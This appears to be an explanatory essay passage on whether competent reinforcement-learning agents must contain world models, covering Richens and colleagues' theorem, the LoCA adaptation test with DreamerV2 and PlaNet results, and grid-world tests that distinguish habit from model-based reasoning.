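In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove mathematically, without relying on tests, that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. By "contain", they mean that someone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate roughly how likely each action is to lead to each state.

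The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose "left" moves the grid-world agent left 90% of the time. The agent can aim for "left" to work at most 17 times in 20 presses, or more than 17 times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent picks "more than 17", which has a 68% chance. If the threshold is raised to 18, it picks "at most 18", which has a 61% chance. Because its choice switches at 18 out of 20, an observer can infer that the key is about 90% reliable.

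If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For P = 0.9 and n = 101, the estimate is within 4.2 percentage points if the agent is perfect (δ = 0), and within 6 points if it succeeds only half as often as the best agent (δ = 0.5). For n = 1, the formula gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model. It has to know which key is most likely to work, but not how likely.

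The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it sees the full state and chooses without randomness. It also assumes that the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose at random, and requires competence at fewer goals, but it still assumes fixed probabilities.

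For this reason, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a competent agent will recover quickly from a remapping. An agent could have a perfect response stored for every situation and goal, and no way to change any of them. It would meet all the theorem's conditions, and an observer could extract an accurate model from its choices. But if "left" and "right" were swapped, it would keep using its old responses forever, and the extracted model would still describe the old keys.

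Treating the mapping as a hidden part of the state that switches at a constant rate would keep the probabilities fixed. But an agent competent in that environment can already recover from swaps, so applying the theorem would mean assuming the ability in question. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. They add that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

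### Models that fail to update

Agents built around a world model can also fail to adapt. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test checks for this. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced the test, drawing on neuroscience experiments that separate model-based behaviour from habit. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified it.

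In LoCA, an agent first learns to reach one of two exits, which pay 4 and 2. The reward at the better exit then drops to 1 without notice, and the agent continues training while confined to a small zone around that exit. The researchers then test it from starting points all over the environment. An agent that plans with an up-to-date model should head for the other exit, even from places it hasn't revisited. The change affects a reward and not the controls, but the agent has the same problem as after a remapping, because it must replace one belief and keep the rest.

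Wan and colleagues compared three simple model-learning methods that did equally well before the change. Only one adapted, by using its model to revise its estimates for places all over the grid. Another revised only its estimate for the square it was on, so its estimates outside the zone never reflected the change. The third predicted two steps ahead on the assumption that the agent would keep behaving as before.

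A method with no model scored higher than the two that failed. It kept going to the first exit and collected a reward of 1 each time, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Someone judging by reward alone would therefore have concluded that the wrong agent had a model.

PlaNet and DreamerV2, two methods that learn a world model from images, also failed. When DreamerV2 kept all its past data, it continued to overestimate the reward at the first exit. When the researchers cleared the data, it learned the new reward but forgot what it had learned about everywhere else. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports that deleting old data only from the neighbourhood of new observations substantially improved how well both methods adapted. *Continual Reinforcement Learning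 Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes from the LoCA results that learning a model and planning with it don't by themselves enable an agent to revise only what has changed, and cautions that a local change of reward is a narrow test.

LoCA also places the agent right where the change is, so it doesn't measure whether the agent would have discovered the change on its own. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a version of Dreamer that had learned to avoid lava and failed to discover a shortcut that later opened up. The long way round still worked, so even after 2.5 million more steps the agent had not tried the shortcut, and its model still predicted that the lava would harm it.

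That agent used a world model, but the model gave only one prediction for each action, with no uncertainty. An agent that considers only one mapping has no reason to test it. An agent that doesn't test may therefore have a model and be certain of it.

### Observations that separate habit from reasoning

A single test is weak evidence that an agent has a model if a habit would produce the same test. Suppose an agent with a model presses an untried key after a surprise 90% of the time, and an agent with a habit of trying keys does so 80% of the time. Seeing this once multiplies the odds that the agent has a model rather than a habit by only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. An evaluator needs situations in which the two agents would behave differently, and the table gives four from the grid world.

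| Situation | Habit of trying each key in turn | Reasoning with a model |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" has moved the agent right. Either left and right have swapped or all four directions have reversed, and the route needs all four. | Tries "right" next | Tries "up" or "down", because "right" would move it left in both cases |
| The agent has tried three of four reshuffled keys. | Cannot predict the fourth | Predicts the fourth |
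| All four directions have rotated by the same amount. "Left" has moved the agent up, and the goal is to its right. | Tries keys until one works | Presses "up" at once |
| The agent has found the key that moves it left, which is all it needs. | Tries the remaining keys | Stops testing |

In the first situation, the test depends on which mappings are still possible. The evaluator can change which mappings are possible without changing anything on the screen. If the agent knows that only "left" and "right" could have changed, it should not test "up". The cue in Lampinen and colleagues' second experiment is a weaker version of this manipulation, because it told the agent directly which variables to test.

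For the fourth key, only a prediction counts, because an agent with a habit of trying new keys would press it anyway.

The rotated keys test whether an agent can use symmetry. An agent guessing among the three untried keys would be right one time in three, and right in all five of five separate trials only 0.4% of the time. But four directions can rotate in only three ways, so the agent may have seen them all in training. A fairer test would use a pattern new to the agent, as Lampinen and colleagues did with causal links.

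An agent that tries keys until one works will also stop testing at the right moment, so stopping then doesn't by itself show model-based reasoning. The evaluator should therefore vary the route ahead. The agent has a reason to test "up" in advance if the route later turns upwards beside a ledge, but not if it runs straight to the left. An agent that tests "up" only in the first case is taking the consequences into account.

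A long enough list of fixed rules could imitate any of these behaviours, and *The LoCA Regret* notes that very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour. This explanation becomes less plausible as the list it requires gets longer. With four reshuffled keys that never slip, a table of 17 entries can prescribe all three tests for every possible series of outcomes (one entry for the first test, four for the second and 12 for the third). With 28 reshuffled tools, a table for all 27 tests would need more than 10²⁹ entries. An agent that chooses good tests across many unfamiliar cases of that size is much more likely to be working out which tests to use than following a fixed list.
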